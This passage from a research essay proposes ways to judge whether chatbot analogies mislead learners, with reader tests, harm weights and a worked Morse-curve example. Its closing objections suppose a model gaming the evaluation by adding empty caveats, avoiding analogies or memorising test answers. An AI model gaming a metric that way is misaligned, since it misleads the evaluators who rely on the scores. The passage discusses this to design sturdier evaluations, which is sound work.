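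False inferences usually start with a feature of the source that has no counterpart in the target, such as the poster coming down. The instructions don't ask raters to look for such features. Claude's instructions give the lowest mark for explanatory power to an analogy that "would likely confuse or mislead a learner", but Claude has to work out for itself what a learner might get wrong.

Claude and the students also rated pairings, such as "platelets" with "tiny repair crew", rather than finished explanations. A pairing gets the same score whether or not the explanation adds a caveat, though the caveat may determine what readers believe.

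In another part of the study, Barakat and Kochmar evaluated finished explanations, using software to measure how similar they were in meaning to explanations written by people. Their finding that a list of matching parts improves explanations is based on this similarity score, which rose from 0.72 to between 0.83 and 0.85. The score is a reasonable check that an explanation covers the right material, but a weak test for false inferences, because a misleading explanation can use almost the same words as a good one.

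#### Does giving reasons help?

Claude had to write a short reason before each score. Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999), in *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, found that giving reasons can make people less careful when they judge analogies.

In the experiments, students read pairs of short stories and rated how well they matched from 1 to 5. In one story, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk then gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. An analogous story has the same plot, but with two countries and some computers in place of the hawk, hunter and feathers. A superficially similar story is about an eagle and a sportsman, but the eagle gives the feathers first and the sportsman shoots her anyway. Some students wrote down their reasons before rating each pair. Others solved a crossword first or, in the second experiment, rated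 the pair immediately.

Students who gave reasons rated the matches higher overall in both experiments. In the second, which had 128 participants, they gave superficially similar stories an average of 3.5, compared with 2.8 from students who did a crossword first and 3.0 from those who rated without delay. Ratings of truly analogous stories hardly changed, so the gap between good and bad matches shrank from about one point to 0.4. In the first experiment, with 72 students, the gap did not shrink significantly, and Sieck and colleagues describe the effect as small.

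The students' written comparisons may matter more. In the first experiment, they made an average of 46 comparisons about similarities and only seven about differences. They mostly mentioned single events, such as an attack, and seldom mentioned how one event led to another. Of their claims that two stories shared a deeper structure, 42% were false.

Sieck and colleagues suggest that people look for similarities and find simple ones easier to put into words. Raters who are asked why an analogy works are therefore likely to list its merits. Asking them what is true of the source but false of the target might work better, though the experiments didn't test this. The experiments also don't show whether writing reasons affects a language model the same way.

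### Looking for fallacies

Logicians call a bad argument from analogy a false analogy. Researchers have built several benchmarks to test whether models can recognise fallacies, but a high score is relevant here only if the benchmark includes false analogies.

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Socrates or Smartypants*, built SmartyPat-Bench from 502 posts in a Reddit forum for deliberately bad science questions. In one post, a couple whose doctor says they are going to have a "sun" ask how to harness its energy. The researchers labelled this as both a false analogy and a play on a word with two meanings.

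Nine models received posts like these and had to name the fallacies. They identified between 60% and 75% of the false analogies. On a second set of examples, which the researchers generated using a logic program and a language model, they identified between 65% and 100%.

Xu and colleagues also mixed in 502 sound sentences, and all nine models wrongly flagged many of them as fallacious. Claude 3.7, for example, flagged the advice that beginners should start with a flat board as too general. A developer who used such a model to screen explanations would have to read many false alarms. The models that reasoned at length before answering tended to raise more false alarms, although they were better at naming the type of fallacy. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

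Other benchmarks give less information about analogies:

- Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026), in *Beyond Logical Forms*, tested six models on LOGIC, a collection of 2,449 examples in 13 classes. Accuracy was between 56% and 63% when the models saw only the names of the classes, and rose to as much as 73% when they also saw typical patterns for each fallacy. Some classes combine several fallacies, and the results contain no separate figure for false analogies.
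- Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, included LOGIC and a set of political debates among 46 tasks about arguments. GPT-4.1 scored 0.56 out of 1 on the group of tasks that contains fallacy detection, which again doesn't show how it did on analogies.
- Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, used ten fallacies, none of which is false analogy. They tested whether fallacious arguments could talk a model out of a correct answer. On one set of questions, up to three such arguments led GPT-4 to a wrong answer in about 29% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in about 10%, although the models had known the right answer and rejected the false claim when it came without an argument.

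The result about changed answers matters for any model used as a judge, because a model that can state the relevant fact correctly may still accept a fluent text that suggests the opposite.

Even a perfect fallacy detector would find little to label in most explanations. The couple in the Reddit post say what they conclude from the word "sun", but the false inference from the wanted poster isn't in the text, so a detector couldn't label it. Xu and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem, because most of their posts were questions. "Why do meteors always land in craters?" implies that craters attract meteors. Before the structure of the posts could be analysed, two researchers rewrote each one by hand as an explicit argument, which took about two minutes per post.

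### Asking critical questions

Critical questions, which Walton uses to test arguments, can reveal a text's unstated assumptions. Suppose someone argues that you don't need sunscreen today because they were fine without it yesterday. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, suggest asking whether today's weather will be similar and whether your skin is like theirs. Either question could show why the analogy fails.

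They tested whether models can write such questions, using 220 passages, mostly from political debates and online discussions. Journalists and fact-checkers had labelled almost 5,000 questions about these passages as useful, unhelpful or invalid. A question was useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the text. Eleven models then each wrote three questions for each of the 34 passages in the test set. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote useful questions 57% of the time. This figure may be slightly too low, because a few useful questions didn't match any of the labelled ones and were counted as failures.

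Many of the weaker questions were too general. Half of those from one family of models followed one of two templates, such as asking what evidence a speaker gives for a claim. That question applies to almost any explanation and may not help identify what a particular analogy gets wrong.

Models were even worse at judging questions. Calvo Figueras and Agerri used Cohen's kappa to measure how well models agreed with people. Like alpha, kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It never exceeded 0.1 when models had to decide for themselves whether a question was useful, but it reached 0.57 when Claude only had to find the equivalent question on the experts' list.

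Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025), in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, found a similar weakness in a system that won a competition on this task. One small model wrote eight questions about a passage, and another chose the best three. Of the chosen questions, 59% were useful, compared with 56% for a random choice and 94% for a perfect one. The system could write good questions but was barely better than chance at picking them, much as GPT-4o gained little by choosing among its own analogies.

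These models are small and now fairly old, and political debates differ from explanations of science. Still, the results suggest that for a common subject such as vaccines, experts could list the false beliefs people tend to form, and software could check whether an explanation invites any of them. This check is closer to the matching task, which the models did moderately well. It wouldn't help with an unusual analogy whose false inferences aren't on the list.

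### Checking each inference

The most direct way to detect a misleading analogy is to list what it implies about the target as literal claims and check each one against a reliable source. A further step is to test whether readers draw those inferences. Here is how this might look for the comparison between platelets and a repair crew.

| What the analogy suggests | Is it true of platelets? | Question for readers |
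|---|---|---|
| The crew goes to the damage and closes the gap | Yes | How do platelets stop bleeding? |
| A crew that needs help calls for more workers | Yes, platelets in a wound release substances that attract others | Why do more platelets gather at a wound? |
| The crew rebuilds what was broken | Mostly not. Platelets help with healing, but other cells rebuild the wall of the blood vessel | What repairs the wall of the blood vessel? |
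| The crew leaves when the job is done | No, they become part of the plug | What happens to the platelets in a wound once the bleeding stops? |

A writer can see from this table what to correct, which a rating doesn't show. The table also separates the facts about platelets, which an evaluator can look up, from the question of what readers believe, which takes an experiment to answer.

The first column is the hardest to fill in. The task is similar to writing critical questions, which the best model did successfully a little over half the time. Experts may also overlook an inference because they would never draw it themselves. Asking a few beginners what they conclude from the explanation would probably be a better start.

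Unstated inferences are easier to check once they are written down. Software such as MedScore could check them if someone first added them to the text of the answer. The wording would have to be precise, because "platelets leave" could mean that they leave the wound at once, which is false, or that the body eventually removes the clot, which is true.

#### Testing readers

To learn how common a false belief is, evaluators can give some readers the analogy and others a plain explanation, then ask both groups the questions in the last column. The questions shouldn't contain the false claim, because a question like "Do platelets leave the wound after the bleeding stops?" could suggest the idea to someone who had never considered it.

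Such tests need more readers than one might expect. A standard approximation for the number in each group is

```
n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of readers in the two groups who hold the false belief. The number 7.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of significance. If 30% of readers hold the belief after the analogy and 10% after the plain explanation, each group needs about 60 people. If the shares are 15% and 10%, each group needs about 680. Testing every analogy a chatbot writes in this way is clearly impossible, but developers could test a sample, or the analogies that the model uses most often.

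A cheaper option is to simulate the readers by having a language model play a beginner who has read only the explanation. This could produce hundreds of answers in a few minutes, and some might reveal inferences the evaluator missed. But the model's training data included descriptions of what platelets do, so its answers may draw on those instead of the explanation. In playing a beginner, it may also make mistakes that real beginners don't. Before relying on simulated readers, evaluators should therefore compare them with people on a few analogies to see whether both make the same mistakes about as often.

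The benchmarks above cover single steps of this procedure, and none tests the whole procedure on analogies. Mistakes at one step carry over to the next. If an evaluator lists only half of the false inferences, even perfect fact-checking will miss the other half.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

All three methods can fail if the judge believes the false claim the analogy suggests. A judge who thinks that electrons circle the nucleus like planets will rate the solar system highly as an analogy for the atom. The same judge will find no fallacy in that conclusion and may mark it as true without looking it up.

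Something similar happened in the instructions that Barakat and Kochmar gave to Claude. One of the ten scored examples is a comparison of the atom to the solar system, which gets 3 out of 3 for both mapping soundness and explanatory power. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* cites the same analogy as a common but incorrect one. Another example, which compares an electric circuit to water in pipes, gets top marks on all three scales and a note that a learner could use it to make correct predictions. Many of its predictions are correct, but Gentner and Gentner found that students who thought of electricity as water tended to get parallel resistors wrong.

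The high scores are defensible if the scales measure how much an analogy initially helps a beginner. But a judge trained on these scores may rate an analogy as safe because it is familiar.

Barakat and Kochmar chose a judge from outside the 12 models they were testing, to reduce bias. This should help if models rate their own style more highly, but it helps less with misconceptions, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. Human raters can share a misconception too. Seven students who had all learned that a failing heart has stretched too far would agree that a misleading analogy based on that idea was accurate.

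Checking each inference offers some protection because an evaluator can take the facts from a source outside the judge, but that source has to be accurate. Spiro and colleagues found the mistaken idea of the overstretched heart in popular medical textbooks, so a judge that used one of them would confirm the error.

Evaluators can look for this weakness by testing the judge on analogies whose false inferences researchers have documented. For example, they could have it score an explanation that compares a failing heart to an overstretched muscle fibre, without hinting that anything is wrong. If the score is high, they could ask it separately what causes the heart to weaken. Its answer would show whether it repeats the misconception or can give the correct cause but failed to apply it when scoring. Better instructions might help if it can give the correct cause.

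## What criteria should an evaluation use?

A writer can use a list of false inferences to fix an explanation, but an evaluator also has to decide which false inferences matter, what counts as a correction, and when to reject an explanation. The six criteria below are a proposal for making those decisions. They draw on research on learning, memory and argument, but nobody has tested them, and a trial might show that some are too strict or flag the wrong explanations.

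An evaluator who uses them judges each invited inference separately, not the analogy as a whole.

Before reading the explanation, the evaluator writes down who the reader is, what they asked, and which facts a good answer would contain. Doing this first helps because a fluent explanation makes it hard to notice what is missing. The evaluator then collects invited inferences by asking a few beginners what they conclude from the explanation and an expert what learners usually get wrong.

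### Six criteria

| Criterion | Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated correspondences are true | Write each stated match as two literal sentences, one about the source and one about the target, and check both | "Cooks prepare dishes" and "ribosomes build proteins" | An object in the source breaks physical laws, or changes its role halfway through |
| The relation that carries the lesson holds in the target for the same reason | Write the lesson in one sentence, add what makes it true in the source, and look up whether that is also true of the target | Carbon dioxide builds up, like bathwater, because more comes in than goes out | A saggy balloon is weak because it has stretched too far, but a failing heart is weak for another reason |
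| Likely and important inferences are true or corrected | Check each inference on the list against a reliable source, then look for a correction of the false ones | The steroid inhaler is like a fire extinguisher, but the patient must use it every day | The fire extinguisher on its own |
| Central features are not omitted | Look for each fact on the list made beforehand | A cell wall is like a castle wall, but it lets water and certain other molecules through | The castle wall on its own, for a reader who asked how plant cells take in water |
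| Caveats name the break and give the correct fact | Read the caveat by itself and ask which conclusion it corrects and what is true instead | "Unlike a poster, a vaccine can protect you after it has gone, because your body keeps cells that recognise the virus" | "Of course, no analogy is perfect" |
| The explanation stands without the analogy | Delete everything about the source and see whether the rest answers the question | The vaccine answer with the guards, which still explains how long protection lasts | The original wanted-poster answer, which has almost nothing left |

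The criterion about reasons applies Bartha's tests to subjects whose facts are already known. It is necessary because an evaluator who checked only whether a failing heart looks like a saggy balloon would accept the comparison, since both get big, and would miss the wrong cause it implies. Spiro and colleagues point out that the resemblance is also imperfect, because a saggy balloon has slack walls and the walls of an enlarged heart carry more tension.

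An explanation should fail for omitting a fact only if the fact appears nowhere in it, because literal sentences can cover what the analogy leaves out. Those sentences should appear near the analogy, because some readers stop reading once the analogy seems clear.

Requiring the explanation to stand without the analogy is the most debatable of the six criteria, because many short, harmless answers would fail it. The criterion is there because readers may forget the comparison but keep the conclusion they drew from it, or may misunderstand the analogy's source. An evaluator could reasonably waive it when the reader is a small child.

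A writer can usually fix an omission, an empty caveat or an uncorrected inference by adding a sentence. But if the main relation holds in the target for a different reason than in the source, adding a sentence probably won't fix the analogy, and the writer should look for another one or use none.

Raters who score analogies on general scales often disagree, so two evaluators should apply the criteria separately and record the fact that justifies each failing mark. They may still disagree, but they can use these notes to identify what they disagree about.

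### Testing what readers conclude

An evaluator can look up whether an inference from an analogy is false, but can only guess how many readers will draw it. Advertising regulators have the same problem, because an advertisement can mislead people without containing a false sentence. According to Andrews and Maronick (1995), the US Federal Trade Commission prefers direct evidence of what consumers thought when they read the advertisement. For widely distributed advertisements, that means a survey.

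Such surveys need a comparison group. The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for American judges, asks whether a survey that tests a causal claim had an appropriate one. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2008), the comparison group in intellectual property cases usually sees material as close as possible to the original but without the contested element. Lawyers can then subtract the confusion that would have occurred anyway.

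For an explanation, the contested element is the analogy, so the plain explanation should contain the same facts and be about the same length. The evaluator assigns readers to the two versions at random. A reader endorses a false inference if they state it in answer to an open question or choose it from several options. For each false inference i:

```
d_i = share endorsing i after the analogy
      − share endorsing i after the plain explanation

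harm = w_1 × d_1 + w_2 × d_2 + ... + w_n × d_n
```

The weight w_i reflects how serious it would be for someone to believe inference i. Professional translators already score errors this way. *Preliminary Stage* describes a scheme in which, by default, a neutral error counts 0, a minor error 1, a major error 5 and a severe error 25.

The following example applies the weights 1, 5 and 25 to the comparison between a steroid inhaler and a fire extinguisher. All the numbers are invented. Each group has 200 readers.

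| False inference | w | After the analogy | After the plain explanation | d | w × d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The steroid is only for days with symptoms | 25 | 24% | 6% | 0.18 | 4.50 |
| The steroid will stop an attack | 25 | 9% | 4% | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| The steroid cools the airways | 1 | 30% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The steroid works by relaxing the muscles around the airways | 5 | 12% | 22% | −0.10 | −0.50 |
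| Sum | | | | | 5.45 |

A sum of 5.45 is equivalent to giving one severe false belief to about 22 more readers in every hundred, since 5.45 / 25 is about 0.22. In the last row, d is negative because the analogy draws attention to inflammation, so fewer readers confuse the steroid with a reliever, which, unlike the steroid, relaxes the muscles.

The evaluator should also report how uncertain each figure is. With 200 readers per group, the 95% confidence interval for the inference about symptoms runs from about 0.11 to 0.25. For the inference about attacks, it runs from almost zero to about 0.10, so that result might be mostly due to chance.

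An evaluation should also report two other measures alongside the sum. The first is accuracy gained, the rise in correct answers about what the explanation was meant to teach. In the invented example, after reading the analogy, 78% of readers might correctly say what the steroid acts on, compared with 66% after the plain explanation, a gain of 12 percentage points. The second is readers' confidence in their wrong answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, it might average 3.9 after the analogy and 3.1 after the plain explanation.

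Confidence matters because people who are sure of a wrong answer have little reason to check it. In the test by Shao and colleagues, students who had read the analogy were significantly more confident on one question about blood sugar, but no more accurate. The comparison is rough because the people who get a question wrong in one group may differ from those who do in the other.

An evaluation should report the three measures separately, because a combined score would hide too much. An analogy that raises accuracy but also leads some patients to stop taking their medicine needs a correction, even if its combined score is "fairly good."

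The plain explanation needs checking too, because chatbots also make factual errors without analogies. A faulty plain explanation would give readers false beliefs and make the analogy look better by comparison. Law Journal Newsletters similarly cautions that, with complex material, a control may subtract more than background noise.

The difference d can also be zero when 40% of readers in both groups believe something false. The analogy has then done no extra damage, but neither explanation is good enough. The evaluator should therefore publish both shares as well as d.

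### Why one grave false inference should be enough to fail

In the invented example, the average of the four values of d is only 0.08. An evaluator could lower it to below 0.02 by adding sixteen harmless inferences that nobody draws, without changing how many patients stop taking their steroid.

The weighted sum resists this kind of dilution, but benefits elsewhere can still cancel a serious harm. If the analogy corrected eleven more misconceptions as effectively as the one about muscles, the sum would fall to about zero, even though other people's better understanding does not help a patient who ends up in hospital.

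A fixed rule avoids both problems. A false inference is grave if acting on it could seriously or permanently harm the reader or someone else. An analogy fails if readers are likely to draw a grave false inference and the explanation doesn't correct it, or if a reader test shows that the analogy makes more people believe such an inference. The analogy still fails if it improves accuracy elsewhere.

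The European Parliament scores translations on a similar principle. It gives a minor error a weight of 50, a major one 150 and a critical one 1,500, and it defines a critical error as one that makes the content unfit for use.

The rule is strict, but satisfying it usually takes little work. A writer who adds "Use it every day, even when you feel well" may be able to keep the fire extinguisher analogy if a new test shows that the added sentence works.

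Reader tests are a poor way to find serious mistaken inferences that very few people draw. To detect a rise from 1% to 2% in the share of readers who draw such an inference, an evaluator would need about 2,300 readers in each group. If the inference could kill someone, the writer should correct it without waiting for the test.

Few false inferences would be grave outside medicine, law, money and physical safety. An explanation of a physics graph probably contains no grave ones, but it can still fail the criteria.

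### A tug-of-war between two atoms

Sirnoorkar and colleagues quote a chatbot's explanation of the Morse curve in which two friends, Hydro and Gen, play tug-of-war. At first they stand a long way from each other, at opposite ends of a rope. Because they are keen to play, their attraction grows as the gap between them shrinks, which the chatbot compares to the potential energy going down. They then find a perfect spot, neither too far apart nor too close, which represents the equilibrium distance. The chatbot also compares this spot to the bottom of a slide, where the friends are happiest, have the least energy and stay put.

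The researchers classified this answer as an analogy and described how its parts correspond to the curve. They did not score its accuracy, so they neither found nor overlooked the problems below.

The prompt's instructions were to use language a seven-year-old would understand, but college students read the answers, and the exercise was meant to make the curve clearer to them. The answers are therefore evaluated here as explanations for a college student.

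#### Where the pull is strongest

A student is likely to conclude that the atoms attract each other most strongly at the equilibrium distance, because the friends' attraction grows until they reach the perfect spot. The formula for the curve shows that this is false:

```
U(r) = D[(1 − e^(−a(r − r0)))² − 1]
```

U is the potential energy, r the distance between the atoms, r0 the equilibrium distance, D the depth of the curve's lowest point, and a a number that sets how narrow the dip is. To simplify, write z for e^(−a(r − r0)). At r0, z is 1, and it shrinks towards zero as the atoms move apart. The formula becomes

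```
U = D[(1 − z)² − 1] = D(z² − 2z)
```

Oregon State University's *Force and Potential Energy* gives the rule that connects energy to force, which is that the force is minus the slope of the potential energy. Where the curve slopes upwards to the right, the force therefore pulls the atoms together. Since z changes with distance at the rate −az, the slope is

```
pull = dU/dr = D(2z − 2)(−az) = 2aD(z − z²)
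```

At r0, z − z² is 1 − 1, so the pull is zero. To find where it is greatest, rewrite z − z² as 1/4 − (z − 1/2)². This is largest when z is 1/2:

```
e^(−a(r − r0)) = 1/2
r = r0 + ln 2 / a
greatest pull = 2aD × 1/4 = aD/2
```

*Single versus double bond breakage in a Morse chain under tension* (Mauguière, Collins and colleagues, 2012) derives the same two values from a different problem, in which a steady force pulls a particle away from the wall it is bound to. If the force is exactly aD/2, the particle has one resting position, at r0 + ln 2 / a. If the force is greater, it has none.

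The table uses the values for a hydrogen molecule from *Rotation and vibration of diatomic molecule in the spatially-dependent mass Schrodinger equation* (2009). Distances are in ångströms (Å), which are ten-billionths of a metre.

| Distance | Potential energy, as a share of D | Overall force, as a share of the greatest pull |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 Å | −2% | 5%, pulling together |
| 2.00 Å | −17% | 32%, pulling together |
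| 1.50 Å | −41% | 71%, pulling together |
| 1.10 Å | −75% | 100%, pulling together |
| 0.90 Å | −93% | 78%, pulling together |
| 0.74 Å (r0) | −100% | None |
| 0.60 Å | −90% | 167%, pushing apart |

The chatbot's sentence about growing attraction is true for most of the friends' walk but false over the last 0.36 Å, where the overall pull drops from its maximum to zero.

The chatbot's sentence is correct if "attraction" means only the attractive part of the force. In the formula D(z² − 2z), the term with 2z represents attraction and the term with z² represents repulsion. The attractive part does keep growing as the atoms approach, but the repulsive part grows faster, so the overall pull disappears. A student can't arrive at this reading, because the chatbot never mentions repulsion.

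#### The missing push

Repulsion is the most important omission. *Interatomic potentials* (2022) notes that the repulsion between two atoms grows roughly exponentially as they get closer. This repulsion explains the steep left side of the curve and why there is an equilibrium distance. The chatbot says the friends shouldn't stand too close, but doesn't say what would happen if they did.

Tug-of-war has nothing that corresponds to the repulsion between atoms. If the players walk towards each other, the rope goes slack and doesn't push them apart. The game doesn't explain a preferred distance either, because two evenly matched players can be deadlocked at any distance the rope allows. In a molecule, the equilibrium distance is where the attraction between the atoms balances the repulsion. The relation the analogy is meant to teach therefore doesn't hold for the same reason in both cases, and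 this alone would justify a different analogy.

Some of the stated correspondences are also false. The friends "stay put" at the perfect spot, but the diagram in front of the students shows an atom vibrating around the equilibrium distance. At that distance, the atoms have the least potential energy but the most kinetic energy (the energy of motion), and their total energy doesn't change. The paper pairs the friends' desire to play with potential energy, but in the chatbot's story the desire rises as the potential energy falls.

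#### Atoms that want things

The chatbot explains the curve by what Hydro and Gen want. Many people like such explanations. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Students prefer teleological explanations* summarises research by Vicente Talanquer in which students compared explanations of why oxygen atoms tend to form two bonds. Among second-semester general chemistry students, 74% preferred the answer that two bonds satisfy a rule about full outer shells. The other answer described how the atom's electrons can pair up with those of other atoms.

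An anthropomorphic explanation can mislead by citing a wish instead of a force. According to another Royal Society of Chemistry document, the explanation that atoms "want" full shells involves no physical force, and students who start from it often see bonding and forces as largely unrelated. *Learners' anthropomorphic thinking* quotes Taber and Watts, who call anthropomorphism "strong" when desires that atoms don't have serve as the explanation.

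Explaining things by what they want isn't always harmful. *The role of anthropomorphisms in students' reasoning about chemical structure and bonding* (Manneh, Hamza and colleagues, 2018) analysed eight sequences of students' reasoning. In two, the students explained everything by what atoms want. In the other six they also used technical relations, and in three of those the combination led to a reasonable explanation. An evaluator should therefore check whether the text also gives a physical cause. The tug-of-war answer doesn't give one, because the friends come closer in order to play and stop where they feel happy.

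The answer also has no caveats. Without its analogies of friends, a rope and a slide, a student would learn only that the potential energy falls as the atoms approach and that its lowest point is the most stable. Both points are correct, but the answer doesn't explain why they are true.

#### Would the student have believed it anyway?

Nobody has tested how many readers of the tug-of-war answer think the pull is greatest at the equilibrium distance, or how many would think so without reading it. The second number could be high. One student in the same study, explaining the curve without any analogy, wrote that the atoms most want to be together at its lowest point. *Into the Void* (2025), a technical paper that uses a similar curve, labels the lowest point "strongest attraction". Becker and Cooper (2014) suggest in *College chemistry students' understanding of potential energy* that undergraduates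 may rely on intuitive interpretations of potential energy instead of on how it relates to forces.

So the belief may come largely from reading a low point on a graph as a strong bond, and d for this inference could be small in a reader test. The answer would still fail, because a student who asks for help with this curve needs to know that the force depends on its slope.

#### A rewritten explanation

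The slide, which the chatbot mentions only in passing, is a better starting point than the rope:

> The curve shows the potential energy of two atoms at each distance from each other. A marble in a valley of the same shape can illustrate how they move, with its position from left to right standing for the distance between them. When the atoms are very close, they push each other apart, like a marble rolling down the steep left side, and when they are further apart, they pull each other together, like a marble rolling down the right side. The push or pull is stronger where the ground is steeper. They cancel out at the bottom, where the ground is level. The ground is also almost level far to the right, because distant atoms hardly affect each other. A real marble slows down and stops at the bottom, but the atoms keep moving in and out, and they are fastest as they pass the distance where the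 push and pull cancel.

This is shorter than the original. A force pushes both a marble on a slope and an atom in a molecule towards lower potential energy, and the force is stronger where the slope is steeper, so the main relation holds for the same reason in both. A student can work out that the pull is greatest partway up the right side. The last paragraph corrects the most likely false inference, that the atoms come to rest. The sentences about pushing, pulling and moving still make sense without the marble and the valley.

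The obvious alternative would have been a spring, which students often chose. The analogy works well near the equilibrium distance. But a spring pulls harder the further it stretches, while the pull between atoms fades beyond a certain distance, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the bond never breaks.

The valley could also mislead a reader into picturing the atoms travelling up and down hills. *Examining student ability to interpret and use potential energy diagrams* (2011) reports that many students struggle to relate such graphs to real systems, and that some mistake them for graphs of position over time. The third sentence of the rewrite is meant to prevent this misreading of the valley, but only a test could show whether it does.

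For an actual seven-year-old, it would be enough to say that the atoms pull on each other when they are a little way apart and push each other away when they get too close.

### Objections

Testing one analogy on two groups of 60 readers, at ten minutes per reader, takes 20 hours of people's time. A developer would have to save such tests for the most common analogies and for areas where mistakes are dangerous. For the rest, software could look for empty caveats and check stated facts, and experts could examine a sample. Results for one wording may not apply to another, especially one that leaves out a caveat.

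Any analogy invites more inferences than an evaluator can write down, but two evaluators can estimate how many false ones they have missed by comparing their lists. Suppose one lists eight false inferences, the other lists six, and four are on both lists, so they have found ten in total. The method ecologists use to estimate an animal population from the overlap between two catches gives 8 × 6 / 4 = 12, so about two are missing. The true number is probably higher, because two evaluators are likely to overlook the same things.

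A pass therefore means only that nobody found a reason to fail the explanation. Open questions in the reader test may also reveal an inference that isn't on the list.

The sum also depends on how evaluators divide up the list. "The steroid is only for bad days" and "I can stop the steroid when I feel well" are almost the same belief, and counting both would nearly double the measured harm. Evaluators should merge inferences that would lead a reader to the same mistake, and finalize the list before seeing any results.

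There is no correct answer to how many minor misunderstandings equal one severe one, so any weights are subjective. Translators also disagree about how to weight errors. In the default scheme above, a major error counts 5 times as much as a minor one and the most serious errors count 25 times as much, while the European Parliament uses 3 and 30.

An evaluator can check whether the choice of weights changes the result. Suppose that comparing the steroid to brushing your teeth invites one false inference, that missing a few days hardly matters, with a weight of 5 and an invented d of 0.12. Its sum is 0.6, compared with 5.45 for the fire extinguisher analogy. With the European Parliament's ratios, the sums are 0.36 and 6.8. The toothbrush analogy does better with both sets of weights. If two sensible sets of weights gave opposite results, the evaluator should say that the test doesn't settle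 which analogy is better. If the evaluator publishes the shares, anyone who disagrees with the weights can recalculate the sums.

The rule about grave inferences needs less agreement, since people only have to decide which mistakes belong in the top category. For medical explanations, doctors and patients should decide this together, because patients know better than doctors how people actually use inhalers.

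A model trained to score well on these criteria may learn to attach a caveat to everything. This would happen if evaluators rewarded the number of caveats. The proposed criteria instead give credit for a caveat only if it states the correct fact, and in the reader test a caveat improves the score only if it leaves fewer people with the false belief. Evaluators could also compare versions of an explanation with and without each caveat, and tell the model to drop those that make no difference.

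A model could also learn to avoid analogies completely. A plain explanation always has a harm score of zero, because the test compares it with itself. This is one reason to report accuracy gained, which rises when an analogy teaches something the plain explanation doesn't.

Finally, a model might learn to answer the test's questions without getting better at explaining, for example by always adding a sentence about daily use when a steroid comes up. That habit would do more good than harm. To check whether the model has learned anything more general, evaluators should test it on analogies and their false inferences that were kept out of training.
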